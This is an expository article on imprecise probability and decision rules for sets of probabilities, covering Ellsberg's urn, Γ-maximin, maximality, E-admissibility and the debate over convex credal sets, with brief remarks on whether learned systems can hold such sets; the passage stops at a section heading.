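# Decisions with sets of probabilities, and whether learned systems can hold them

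## Sets of probabilities and why someone would use one

Most formal accounts of rational belief represent a person's uncertainty by a single probability distribution. Every proposition gets a number between 0 and 1, the numbers follow the laws of probability, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected value. A rival approach, usually called *imprecise probability*, represents that uncertainty by a set of distributions. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use such models, mostly where evidence is thin or conflicting. The same choice arises for systems trained on data, which ordinarily return one number per outcome even when little of their training data is relevant to the case.

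One complaint about single distributions is that they demand more precision than anyone has grounds for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of whether global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone may be willing to give this a probability of 0.75, but it is hard to see what would make 0.75 right and 0.7497 wrong. Another complaint is that a single probability shows which way the evidence leans but not how much evidence there is. A coin that landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get 0.5 for heads on the next toss.

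### Credences, credal sets and expected values

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A probability function p gives each proposition X a credence p(X), which is 1 if X is certain. If two propositions exclude one another, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. A *credal set* is the set P of probability distributions that together represent an agent's beliefs. The term comes from Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who defended such sets from the 1970s on. The Encyclopedia compares the agent's state of belief to a committee whose members each hold a complete and precise opinion.

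The *lower probability* of X is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives X, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The upper probability of X equals one minus the lower probability of not-X, because the member that gives X the highest probability gives not-X the lowest. The standard way to handle new evidence is to update each member separately and take the results as the new set.

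To describe decisions, we also need the notion of a *gamble* f, which pays f(ω) if ω is the true state of the world, in units that the agent values equally. Its expected value under a distribution p is E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), the sum over all states of each state's probability times its payoff. Under a credal set P, the gamble has a set of expected values, one for each p in P. For example, a bet that pays 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise has expected value p(X) under p, so its expected values across the set range from the lower probability of X to the upper.

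### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for sets comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue (black in the original paper) or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random. The table gives four bets, where r, b and y are the probabilities of drawing red, blue and yellow.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value under one distribution | Expected values across the set |
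|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | r | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | r + y | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | b + y | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II and, separately, between III and IV. He reported that they very often chose I and IV. If such a person maximises expected value under a single distribution, choosing I over II requires r > b. Choosing IV over III requires b + y > r + y, and hence b > r. No distribution satisfies both. Neither the size of the prize nor an aversion to risk can explain the choices, because all four bets have the same two possible payoffs.

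Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, while bets III and IV both pay 1 on it, so moving from the first pair to the second adds the same payoff to both bets. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms for expected utility were Ellsberg's target, had postulated that such a change must not alter the choice (the *sure-thing principle*). Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, Savage among them, wanted to keep their choices even after he had shown them the conflict with this principle. These observations were informal and largely of colleagues, but they matter for the argument because a choice that people stand by on reflection is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

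A credal set can describe the urn. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, blue a probability between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Bets I and IV then each have a single expected value, while the expected values of II and III vary across the set. An agent who ranks bets by their lowest expected value, which is one of several possible rules, chooses I over II (1/3 against 0) and IV over III (2/3 against 1/3). The set also contains information that the separate intervals for blue and yellow leave out. Each interval runs from 0 to 2/3, but a bet on both colours together has an expected value of exactly 2/3, because the two probabilities sum to 2/3 in every distribution.

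The set also allows someone to be undecided, which differs from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between I and II would choose II if it paid a cent more. Someone with the set above would still be undecided, because some probabilities in the set would still give I the higher expected payoff and others II. This also limits what a set can explain. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that a set makes Ellsberg's choices permissible but does not, without some further element, explain why a person would positively prefer I and IV.

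### Suspicion, and what later experiments found

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, explain the choices without a set of probabilities. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet often has an edge, so people learn to avoid bets that the other party could have tampered with. They then carry the habit into a laboratory where nobody tampers. A suspicious person who is offered the bet on blue expects few blue marbles, and the same person, offered the bet on red or yellow, expects few yellow ones. Each expectation is a single distribution, with b below 1/3 in the first case and above 1/3 in the second. The contradiction disappears because the person believes the contents of the urn depend on the bet.

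Ellsberg considered rigged urns himself. He supposed that a subject would weigh the ways the experimenter might have cheated and arrive at one composite distribution. He pointed out that subjects are usually indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, so their suspicions seem to balance out. This rules out the suspicion of a fixed bias toward one colour, but subjects could still suspect that the odds move against whatever bet they take, and that suspicion reproduces their choices.

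Researchers have not settled how common the pattern is. The usual reference is a 2015 review by Oechssler and Roomets, which later papers report differently. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) puts the figure at slightly more than half of the subjects across 40 studies, while *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives a median of 59 percent across 39 studies. These may be different averages of nearly the same data. Small changes in method also change the figure a lot. *What I Disbelieve* asked participants for degrees of disbelief, and only 6.4 percent of them showed any aversion to ambiguity. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) is more awkward for defenders of sets. It presents an Ellsberg-like choice that none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion allows. Subjects made this choice just as often as they make the original one, so if both choices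 have the same cause, those models do not capture it.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an investment experiment that yields far more data per person than urn bets. Each of the 154 subjects made 50 choices, each time dividing a budget among three securities that paid out in different states. Subjects knew that one state had probability 1/3 but not how the other two shared the remaining 2/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. Prices changed from round to round, and subjects could avoid the ambiguity entirely by buying equal amounts of the two securities that paid out in the states with undisclosed probabilities. The comparison group was 168 subjects who had done the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely.

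Dembo and colleagues computed how far each subject's budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted each theory. A score of 0.9 means that, judged by that theory, the subject wasted up to a tenth of the budget. Nobody fitted expected utility perfectly, but its scores were about as high when probabilities were unknown as when they were known, and a statistical test found no difference. That alone would favour the single distribution. However, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9 on expected utility, while 68.2 percent did so on a broader class of models that lets the split of the 2/3 vary from one choice to the next.

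A broader class can never fit worse, so the size of that gap needs checking. Dembo and colleagues compared their subjects with simulated ones who made random errors around a single distribution, and the broader class improved the fit more for the real subjects. No other single distribution did much better than the even split. Some of the gain doesn't depend on sets, because a model that keeps one distribution and drops only the expected-utility formula already brings 44.8 percent of subjects above 0.9. Dembo and colleagues also fitted a model that puts extra weight on the worse of the two uncertain payoffs. The best-fitting weight was just above neutral, which suggests a mild aversion on average, but people varied widely.

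These results make it hard to argue that everyone acts on one distribution with some noise. They are weaker evidence that people hold sets of probabilities, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation also fits the choices. A subject who suspected that the odds would be against his portfolio would put the same extra weight on the worse payoff.

### A set, a weighted set and a badly measured belief

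An agent who puts probabilities on the urn's possible contents still bets according to a single distribution. These probabilities form a *second-order* distribution, a probability distribution over distributions. If μ(p) is the weight on each distribution p, then the weighted average of the expected values, Σ μ(p) E_p(f), equals the expected value of f under the averaged distribution Σ μ(p) p. For example, if every number of blue marbles from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average probability of blue is 1/3, and the agent bets exactly as if the urn held thirty of each colour. Other weights can give other averages, but each average is still a single distribution and still cannot satisfy both inequalities.

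The weights do matter for learning. If someone draws a blue marble and puts it back, the agent with equal weights moves from 1/3 to about 0.45 for blue on the next draw, while an agent who knew that there were thirty blue marbles stays at 1/3. So a defender of single distributions can answer the complaint about the two coins by pointing out that the full distribution over sequences of tosses reflects the amount of evidence, even though the probability for the next toss does not. But averaging removes any effect of that difference in evidence on a one-off bet. Economists have models that restore the effect by applying a curved function to each expected value before averaging. Dembo and colleagues note that with a straight-line function, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

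People also mistake a credal set for a single belief that nobody has managed to measure. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, compared this single belief to the contents of a black box. The agent has, or is committed to having, exactly one distribution, but introspection and questioning are too crude to tell which. A set of distributions then lists rival hypotheses about what is in the box. Levi called this *imprecision*. In the case he called *indeterminacy*, the box contains several distributions. The agent may know exactly what he believes and judge that the evidence doesn't justify ruling any of them out, so that each is permissible for calculating expected values.

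The difference affects what an agent should choose in the urn problems. An agent with one unknown distribution must use the same distribution in both choices, so if he takes I over II he ought to take III over IV. On Levi's account, an agent with indeterminate beliefs may take I in one problem and IV in the other. Better introspection would remove imprecision but not indeterminacy, and Levi maintained that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate beliefs. The names are confusing because the research field known as "imprecise probability" covers both. Levi (1999) acknowledged this clash in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* but kept his own usage.

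### Priors and predictions

Discussions of learned systems often distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about how many marbles in the urn are blue is epistemic, because counting them would remove it. Uncertainty about which colour will come out next is partly aleatoric, because some of it would remain even after the count. In the urn's credal set, the probabilities within each member represent chance, and the differences between members represent ignorance. But a second-order distribution can also keep the two apart, so epistemic uncertainty alone is not a reason to use a set.

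A *set of priors* is a credal set that an agent holds before the data arrive. Each member assigns probabilities to the possible observations together with the question of interest, so it determines how to update on new evidence. A *set of predictions* can contain much less information. Suppose an engineer trains an *ensemble* of five neural networks on the same medical scans, starting each from different random settings. For a new scan, their estimates of the chance of a tumour range from 0.62 to 0.81. This range may show only that the five models disagree. It depends partly on the random settings and on what the networks have in common, and it can be wider or narrower than the range that the scans leave open. The five estimates also do not determine how to update each one after a biopsy, because that requires a joint probability for the tumour and the biopsy result. If the engineer averages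 the estimates, the set is replaced by a single probability.

Whether a learned system can hold a set of probabilities depends on this difference, and the system's predictions on one case cannot settle the question. Suppose one prior for the urn puts all its weight on 18 blue marbles and another puts all its weight on 45. For the first draw, they give blue probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Two priors that each spread their weight over all the possible contents can give the same two probabilities. If someone then draws a marble and replaces it a thousand times, and blue comes up 400 times, both priors in the second pair will give blue a probability close to 0.4. The first pair will still give 0.2 and 0.5, because these draws cannot change a prior that puts all its weight on one possible content of the urn.

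## Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

The best option may differ from one member of a credal set to another, so an agent who holds such a set needs a further rule to choose. One rule ranks bets by their lowest expected value across the set, and it reproduces the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have defended several others, and the rules can lead to different choices even with five options and two states of the world.

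### Three rules that rank options and three that reject them

Let P be the credal set and, as before, let E_p(f) be the expected utility of option f under distribution p. Let L(f) and U(f) be the lowest and highest values of E_p(f) across the distributions in P. P is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, so L(f) and U(f) are each attained by some distribution in P.

| Rule | What the agent does |
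|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option with the highest L(f) |
| Γ-maximax | Choose the option with the highest U(f) |
| Hurwicz mixture | Choose the option with the highest ηL(f) + (1 − η)U(f), for a fixed η between 0 and 1 |
| Interval dominance | Reject f if some option g has L(g) > U(f) |
| Maximality | Reject f if some one option g has E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in P |
| E-admissibility | Keep f only if, for at least one p in P, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every option g |

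Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, divide the rules into two groups. Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz mixture reduce each option's range of expected utilities to one number, so they rank all the options, as expected utility does. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility only reject options. Several may remain, and these rules provide no way to choose among them.

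Economists know Γ-maximin as maxmin expected utility. The mixture is named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, and η measures caution. The rule is Γ-maximin when η is 1 and Γ-maximax when η is 0. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, consider Γ-maximin too pessimistic and note that Ellsberg suggested this kind of compromise between the lower and upper values.

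Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference between two similar rules, maximality and E-admissibility, by picturing the set of distributions as a committee of experts. An option is maximal if, for each alternative, some expert likes the option at least as much. It can be a different expert each time, and these experts may disagree widely. An option is E-admissible only if a single expert likes it at least as much as every alternative.

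### Five options under all six rules

Suppose the probability p of an event A could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agent must choose one of five options.

| Option | Payoff if A | Payoff if not A | Expected utility | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0 | p | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| f3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| f4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
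| f5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | p − 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Γ-maximin selects f3, which has the highest value in the L column. Γ-maximax selects f1 or f2, which tie at 0.7. Under the Hurwicz mixture, f1 and f2 both score 0.3η + 0.7(1 − η), or 0.7 − 0.4η, while f3 always scores 0.45, so f3 wins when η exceeds 0.625. The other two options never win, since f5 always scores 0.05 less than f1, and f4 always scores 0.2 less than f3.

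Interval dominance rejects any option whose U is below the highest L, which is 0.45. This rules out only f4, leaving f1, f2, f3 and f5. The rule keeps f5 even though it yields exactly 0.05 less than f1 whether or not A happens, because it compares the lowest expected value of f1, at p = 0.3, with the highest expected value of f5, at p = 0.7. No single distribution gives both values.

Maximality compares options under the same distribution each time. It rejects f5, because f1 is better by 0.05 under every p, and it rejects f4, because f3 is better by 0.2. Option f3 survives because it has a higher expected utility than f1 when p is below 0.45 and than f2 when p is above 0.55. Neither f1 nor f2 eliminates the other, because f1 is better when p is above 0.5 and f2 is better when p is below it. Maximality therefore keeps f1, f2 and f3.

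E-admissibility also rules out f3, the option that Γ-maximin recommends, because f3 is not best under any distribution in the set. Its expected utility is always 0.45, while the better of f1 and f2 has an expected utility of at least 0.5 at every p. Both f1 and f2 remain, since f1 is best when p is at least 0.5 and f2 is best when p is at most 0.5.

### Which rules imply which

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares all of these rules except the Hurwicz mixture. Before applying any of them, Troffaes removes any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the example, this step would remove f4 and f5 without using any probabilities.

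Interval dominance can still keep too many options after this step. Troffaes uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Each option does better than the other in one of the two states. But the option that pays 4 has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which is true of every distribution in the set. So maximality rejects the option that pays 4.1, while interval dominance keeps it.

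Troffaes proved that the following implications hold in general:

- If an option is best by Γ-maximax, it is E-admissible. Some p in the set gives it its highest expected utility U(f), and no other option can exceed U(f) under that p or any other.
- If an option is E-admissible, it is maximal, because nothing can beat it under the distribution that puts it first.
- If an option is maximal, it survives interval dominance. Whenever L(g) exceeds U(f), g beats f under every distribution, so maximality would have rejected f too.
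- If an option is best by Γ-maximin, it is maximal. An option that beat it under every distribution would also have a higher L.

The last argument also applies to the Hurwicz mixture, because an option that is better under every distribution has both a higher L and a higher U. But neither Γ-maximin nor the Hurwicz mixture guarantees E-admissibility, as f3 shows.

The rules also respond differently when the credal set shrinks. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller set can remove options from the list of survivors but never add any. Γ-maximin, however, can switch to a new option. If the agent can rule out every p below 0.6, L(f1) rises to 0.6 and Γ-maximin switches from f3 to f1. If instead p could be anything from 0 to 1, Γ-maximin would still return f3, since L(f) would then be the option's worst payoff. Troffaes regards the shrinking list as an attractive property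 of the rejection rules, though someone who must act today may reasonably value a definite answer more.

### Computing the answers

With finitely many states and options, all six rules reduce to *linear programming*, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, which must be non-negative, sum to 1, and satisfy the bounds that define the credal set, such as 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.7. Because E_p(f) is linear in the probabilities, one program finds L(f) and another finds U(f).

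For n options, Γ-maximin therefore takes n programs and the Hurwicz mixture takes 2n. Kikuti and colleagues show that interval dominance needs 2n − 1, because the agent only has to find the option with the highest L and then compare every other option's U with that L. Maximality can need up to n² − n programs, because for each ordered pair of options f and g, the agent has to check whether the expected value of g − f is positive under every distribution.

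Pairwise comparisons are not enough to check E-admissibility, but the check needs only n programs, one for each option. The program for option f looks for a distribution in the credal set with E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every other option g. For f3, this requires both p ≤ 0.45 (to match f1) and p ≥ 0.55 (to match f2), which is impossible, so f3 is rejected. For f1, p = 0.5 satisfies all the constraints. Utkin and Augustin published this method in 2005. Kikuti and colleagues, who found it independently, trace the idea to earlier work by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli. With 100 options, the method takes 100 programs, each with about 100 extra constraints, while maximality can take as many as 9,900 smaller programs. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a fast filter, since it never rejects an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep.

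The calculations change if the agent may randomise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two options. Utkin and Augustin find the best randomised choice under Γ-maximin with a single program. The Hurwicz mixture is harder. One of their methods solves a separate program for each corner of the credal set, and a set over m states can have up to m! corners. In their example with two options and η = 0.6, the best plan is to take the first option with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9. This plan scores 4.29, compared with 4.2 for taking the first option with certainty. For a single choice without randomisation, however, no rule requires so much computation that this alone would settle which rule to use.

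### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Expected utility theory rests partly on the *independence axiom*, which says that if someone prefers f to g, then for any third option h, they must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h. Someone who uses Γ-maximin can violate this axiom. In the example, they prefer f3 to f1 because its lowest expected utility is 0.45, compared with 0.3 for f1. But they prefer an equal mixture of f1 and f2 to an equal mixture of f3 and f2. The first mixture is worth 0.5 whether or not A happens, because f2 pays exactly when f1 does not. The second is worth 0.225 if A happens and 0.725 if it does not, so its lowest expected utility, at p = 0.7, is 0.375.

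Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), weaken the axiom to allow for such hedging. Their *certainty-independence* requires the preference to stay the same after mixing only when h is constant. A constant h gives the same result in every state, so it cannot hedge anything. If the agent mixes f3 and f1 half and half with the constant f4, their lowest expected utilities become 0.35 and 0.275, so the agent still prefers f3.

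Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*. If the agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them must be at least as good as either. The remaining, more familiar axioms require that the agent can compare any two options, that the comparisons are transitive and continuous, that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and that the agent is not indifferent among all options. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they follow Γ-maximin for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The preferences also determine the set uniquely.

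The theorem shows what someone who uses Γ-maximin is committed to, but it is a weaker argument for adopting the rule. The uncertainty aversion axiom already assumes a taste for hedging, so someone without that taste has no reason to accept it. The axioms also require the agent to compare any two options, whereas one attraction of credal sets was that they let someone remain undecided. Finally, the set in the theorem comes from the agent's preferences, and the axioms don't require it to match the distributions that the evidence leaves open.

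*Objective and Subjective Rationality* addresses the problem of comparing everything by defining two preference relations from one set of priors. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's. In the example, choosing f1 over f5 is objectively rational, but choosing f3 over f1 is only subjectively rational. Γ-maximin then completes the partial ranking when a decision is due. But a person who accepts the partial ranking could complete it by some other rule, so the case for Γ-maximin still depends on the extra caution.

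### Levi against Walley

If a rule led people to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens, that would be a strong reason to drop it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), show that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all avoid such losses, so this test can't decide between them. Suppose an agent accepts only bets that the rule strictly favours over not betting, and that several bets add up to a loss in every state. Under any distribution in the set, their total then has a negative expected value, so at least one of the bets does too. None of the three rules would strictly favour that bet, so the agent would not accept all of them.

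The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on imprecise probability, defended maximality. He interpreted L(f) as the highest price the agent is willing to pay for f. If L(g − f) is positive, the agent would pay something to have g instead of f, which shows that it prefers g. If the agent would not pay to exchange f for any other available option, it has no such preference against f. In the example, f3 is maximal because L(f1 − f3) and L(f2 − f3) are both −0.15.

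Levi thinks this permits too much. In his view, an option is admissible only if it is best under at least one distribution that the agent has not ruled out. He argues that just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility, nobody should judge an option admissible when none of the remaining distributions makes it best. So being undecided between distributions that favour f1 and distributions that favour f2 is no reason to choose f3.

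He also argues that maximality ignores how much better one option is than another. Suppose one bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, while a second wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. The agent may also decline both. The probability of the hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent values every dollar equally. At each probability, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best. Now change the stakes so that each bet wins $45 or loses $55. Declining is then best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility forbids declining in the first case and permits it in the second. Maximality permits it in both, because no single bet beats declining under every distribution.

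Under Levi's rule, whether an option is E-admissible depends on what else is available. f3 is E-admissible when the only alternative is f1 or the only alternative is f2, but not when all three are available. Choices that follow from a single ranking never behave like this, and neither do choices by maximality. Levi accepts this because he thinks an agent with indeterminate probabilities has no single ranking to reveal. He also allows the agent to choose among E-admissible options by a second test, such as the highest L, which makes the choices even less regular. The second test selects f3 when only f1 and f3 are available, but adding f2 makes f3 inadmissible and f1 permissible.

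Still, the expected utility of f3 is never more than 0.25 below that of the best available option, whereas f1 can be 0.4 below (at p = 0.3), and so can f2 (at p = 0.7). A person might sensibly prefer an option that is never far below the best to one that is sometimes the best but sometimes much worse. On Levi's account, this caution is one of the agent's further values. It can help to choose among E-admissible options, but it cannot make an option admissible if, under every permissible distribution, some other option has higher expected utility.

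These verdicts can change if the agent can randomise. A fair coin toss between f1 and f2 has an expected utility of 0.5 under every distribution, so it beats f3 under all of them. If the toss is available, maximality also rejects f3, and Γ-maximin selects the toss. Walley had shown that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when every mixture of the options is available and the credal set is closed and convex. According to Levi, Walley also thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available. Levi replies that they usually are not. He adds that if every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and a theory that infers preferences from such choices would lose its basis. His point is convincing where law or custom forbids deciding by lot, but less so for someone who is alone and has a coin to toss.

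Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. They keep an option if, for each alternative, some distribution in the set makes the option at least as good, but they limit how far apart these distributions may be. With a limit of zero, the same distribution must work for every alternative, which is E-admissibility. With a large enough limit, the rule becomes maximality. For f3, the distributions need to differ by only 0.1 in the probability of A, since f3 is at least as good as f1 at 0.45 and at least as good as f2 at 0.55, so it falls just a little short of E-admissibility. The rule gives a useful measure of how close an option comes, but someone still has to choose the limit, and neither Levi's argument nor Walley's determines it.

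### What pairwise comparison misses

Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, show that pairwise comparisons can recover nearly all of E-admissibility if the credal set is closed and convex and mixtures count as options. They prove that if an option is not E-admissible, some mixture of the E-admissible options has a higher expected utility than it does under every distribution in the set. The coin toss between f1 and f2 is such a mixture for f3.

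This can fail when the set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states and three options. One option has a utility of 0.2 in every state, another has a utility of 1 in the first state and 0 in the others, and a third, g, has utilities of −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. All three options have an expected utility of 0.2 under the distribution that gives the states probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The example uses a convex credal set that has this distribution on its boundary but does not contain it. Under every distribution in the set, at least one of the other two options has a higher expected utility than g, so g is not E-admissible. But neither option, nor any mixture of the two, beats g under every distribution in the set, so g is still maximal.

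If the missing distribution is added to the set, g becomes E-admissible, because it ties for best under that distribution. The maximal options stay the same. An agent's E-admissible choices can therefore show whether the set contains that distribution, but pairwise comparisons cannot, even when the agent may randomise. Choices under Γ-maximin show even less, because they are the same for an open set as for that set with its boundary added. Suppose p can take any value above 0.4 and up to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 if A occurs then has a higher expected utility than a sure 0.4 under every distribution, but Γ-maximin values both at 0.4.

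Teddy Seidenfeld has long held that preferences between pairs of options are too weak a basis for a theory of indeterminate belief. In *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, De Bock (2021) credits him with prompting a more general framework that represents choices from whole sets of options without reducing them to choices between pairs. A single distribution on the boundary will matter little for most practical decisions. Levi's $55 bets are the more serious case for anyone who uses maximality, because the credal set is closed, the options are few, and the two rules still disagree unless the agent can randomise.

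## Convexity and suspension of judgement

Most of the credal sets so far have had no gaps. In the example with five options, the probability of A could take any value from 0.3 to 0.7. But someone might start with only two distributions, perhaps because two experts disagree. A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members, that is, every q = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ with α between 0 and 1. Adding all the averages to a set gives its *convex hull*. Whether an agent ought to add them is disputed.

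### Levi's case for weighted averages

Levi holds that an agent who suspends judgement between two distributions should also admit every weighted average of them. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) reports that he regards each average as a permissible resolution of the conflict between the distributions. An agent that has not resolved the conflict should therefore not exclude any of the averages. For Ellsberg's urn, Levi starts with two distributions, one that gives all of the remaining 2/3 probability to black and one that gives it all to yellow, and then admits every average of the two.

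Averages of two distributions are suitable compromises between them because averaging distributions also averages expected values. If both distributions give f a higher expected value than g, every average of them does too.

*Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) uses convex sets because they are easier to handle, although it acknowledges that taking the convex hull adds distributions and so loses information.

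Sometimes the added distributions look plainly wrong. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die made so that either 1 or 2 has probability 3/12 and the other has 1/12. The even average of the two possible distributions gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/6 each, as for a fair die, although the agent knows that the die is not fair. But an agent can have a credence of 1/6 for the next roll without believing that the die is fair. Kyburg and Pittarelli grant that 1/6 is reasonable for a single bet, but they object that an agent who keeps betting at those odds will lose in the long run.

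### Independent events

A more serious objection, in its simplest version, is that the set of all distributions under which two given propositions are independent is not convex. Kyburg and Pittarelli credit this version to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Levi (2007) reports in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* that the psychologist Duncan Luce raised an objection from independence with him in the 1970s.

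Suppose someone tosses a coin twice. The tosses are independent under each of two distributions, with a heads probability of 0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other.

| | Heads at 0.2 | Heads at 0.8 | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Heads on both tosses | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Heads on both, if independent | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Heads on the second, given heads on the first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

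The first toss is irrelevant to the second under both distributions but not under their average, so the agent has lost a belief that held under both. For a single coin this may be an improvement, because someone who doesn't know the coin's bias should treat a first head as evidence for the higher of the two biases. That is possible under the average but not under either original distribution.

Kyburg and Pittarelli also argue that an agent who prices bets by averaging probabilities can expect to lose money. In their example, a coin's probability p of landing heads is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent sets prices by averaging the probabilities calculated at those two extremes, with equal weights. This gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. An opponent sells the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from the agent for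 $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. The opponent's expected gain in dollars is −250p² + 150p − 12.5, which is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

However, a similar trick works against prices that respect independence. If the agent sets prices by p = 0.3, the same two tickets cost $9 and $31.50. The opponent buys the first and sells the second, and expects to gain 250(p − 0.3)² dollars, which is positive for every p except 0.3. To avoid this, the agent must set prices by an average of the independent distributions that puts weight on the whole range of p from 0.1 to 0.5. The opponent's expected gain, averaged with those weights, is then zero, so it cannot be positive for some values of p without being negative for others. The betting argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the independent distributions to their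 averages.

Levi replies to the independence objection that an agent with indeterminate credences can distinguish relevance from irrelevance only for the credal state as a whole. The first toss is irrelevant to the second if learning its result leaves the set of credences for the second unchanged. In the example, the convex set gives heads on the second toss probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. After a first head, the even average rises from 0.5 to 0.68 and the other averages rise too, but together they still cover the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent therefore still treats the first toss as irrelevant in Levi's sense.

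*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2010) gives an example that this reply does not answer. A doctor must choose a treatment for a patient who may have an allergy. T1 is worth 1 if the patient is not allergic and 0 otherwise, while T2 is worth 1 if the patient is allergic and 0 otherwise. T3 is a plan to give T2 if the day is sunny and T1 if it is cloudy, with 0.01 subtracted from the value of the treatment given. One expert puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sun at 0.2, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the weather and the allergy independent.

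| Plan | Expected utility, expert 1 | Expected utility, expert 2 | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| T2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert thinks T3 is best, so it is not E-admissible if the set contains only their two distributions. Convexity requires the set to include their even average too, and T3 is best under that average. The doctor may then pay to let the weather pick the treatment. The weather is still irrelevant in Levi's sense, because the probability of an allergy ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 whether or not the doctor knows the day is sunny.

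T3 does well under the average because the expert who thinks sun is more likely also thinks the allergy is more likely. A sunny day therefore gives that expert's opinion more weight, which raises the average probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. This is sensible if the experts' weather forecasts indicate how far to trust them on medicine. If they do not, convexity permits a plan that the doctor has good reason to reject.

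The problem also depends on the doctor committing to a whole plan in advance. Suppose the doctor could instead choose T1 or T2 now, or pay 0.01 to learn the weather first. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that their rules for such sequences, which they believe Levi also endorses, forbid paying whether or not the set is convex. In 2007 Levi still endorsed convexity but put off discussing their objections. De Bock later studied the notion of irrelevance behind Seidenfeld's example and found that adopting it has very strong consequences, which might support E-admissibility as the rule for choosing.

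### When convexity changes a choice

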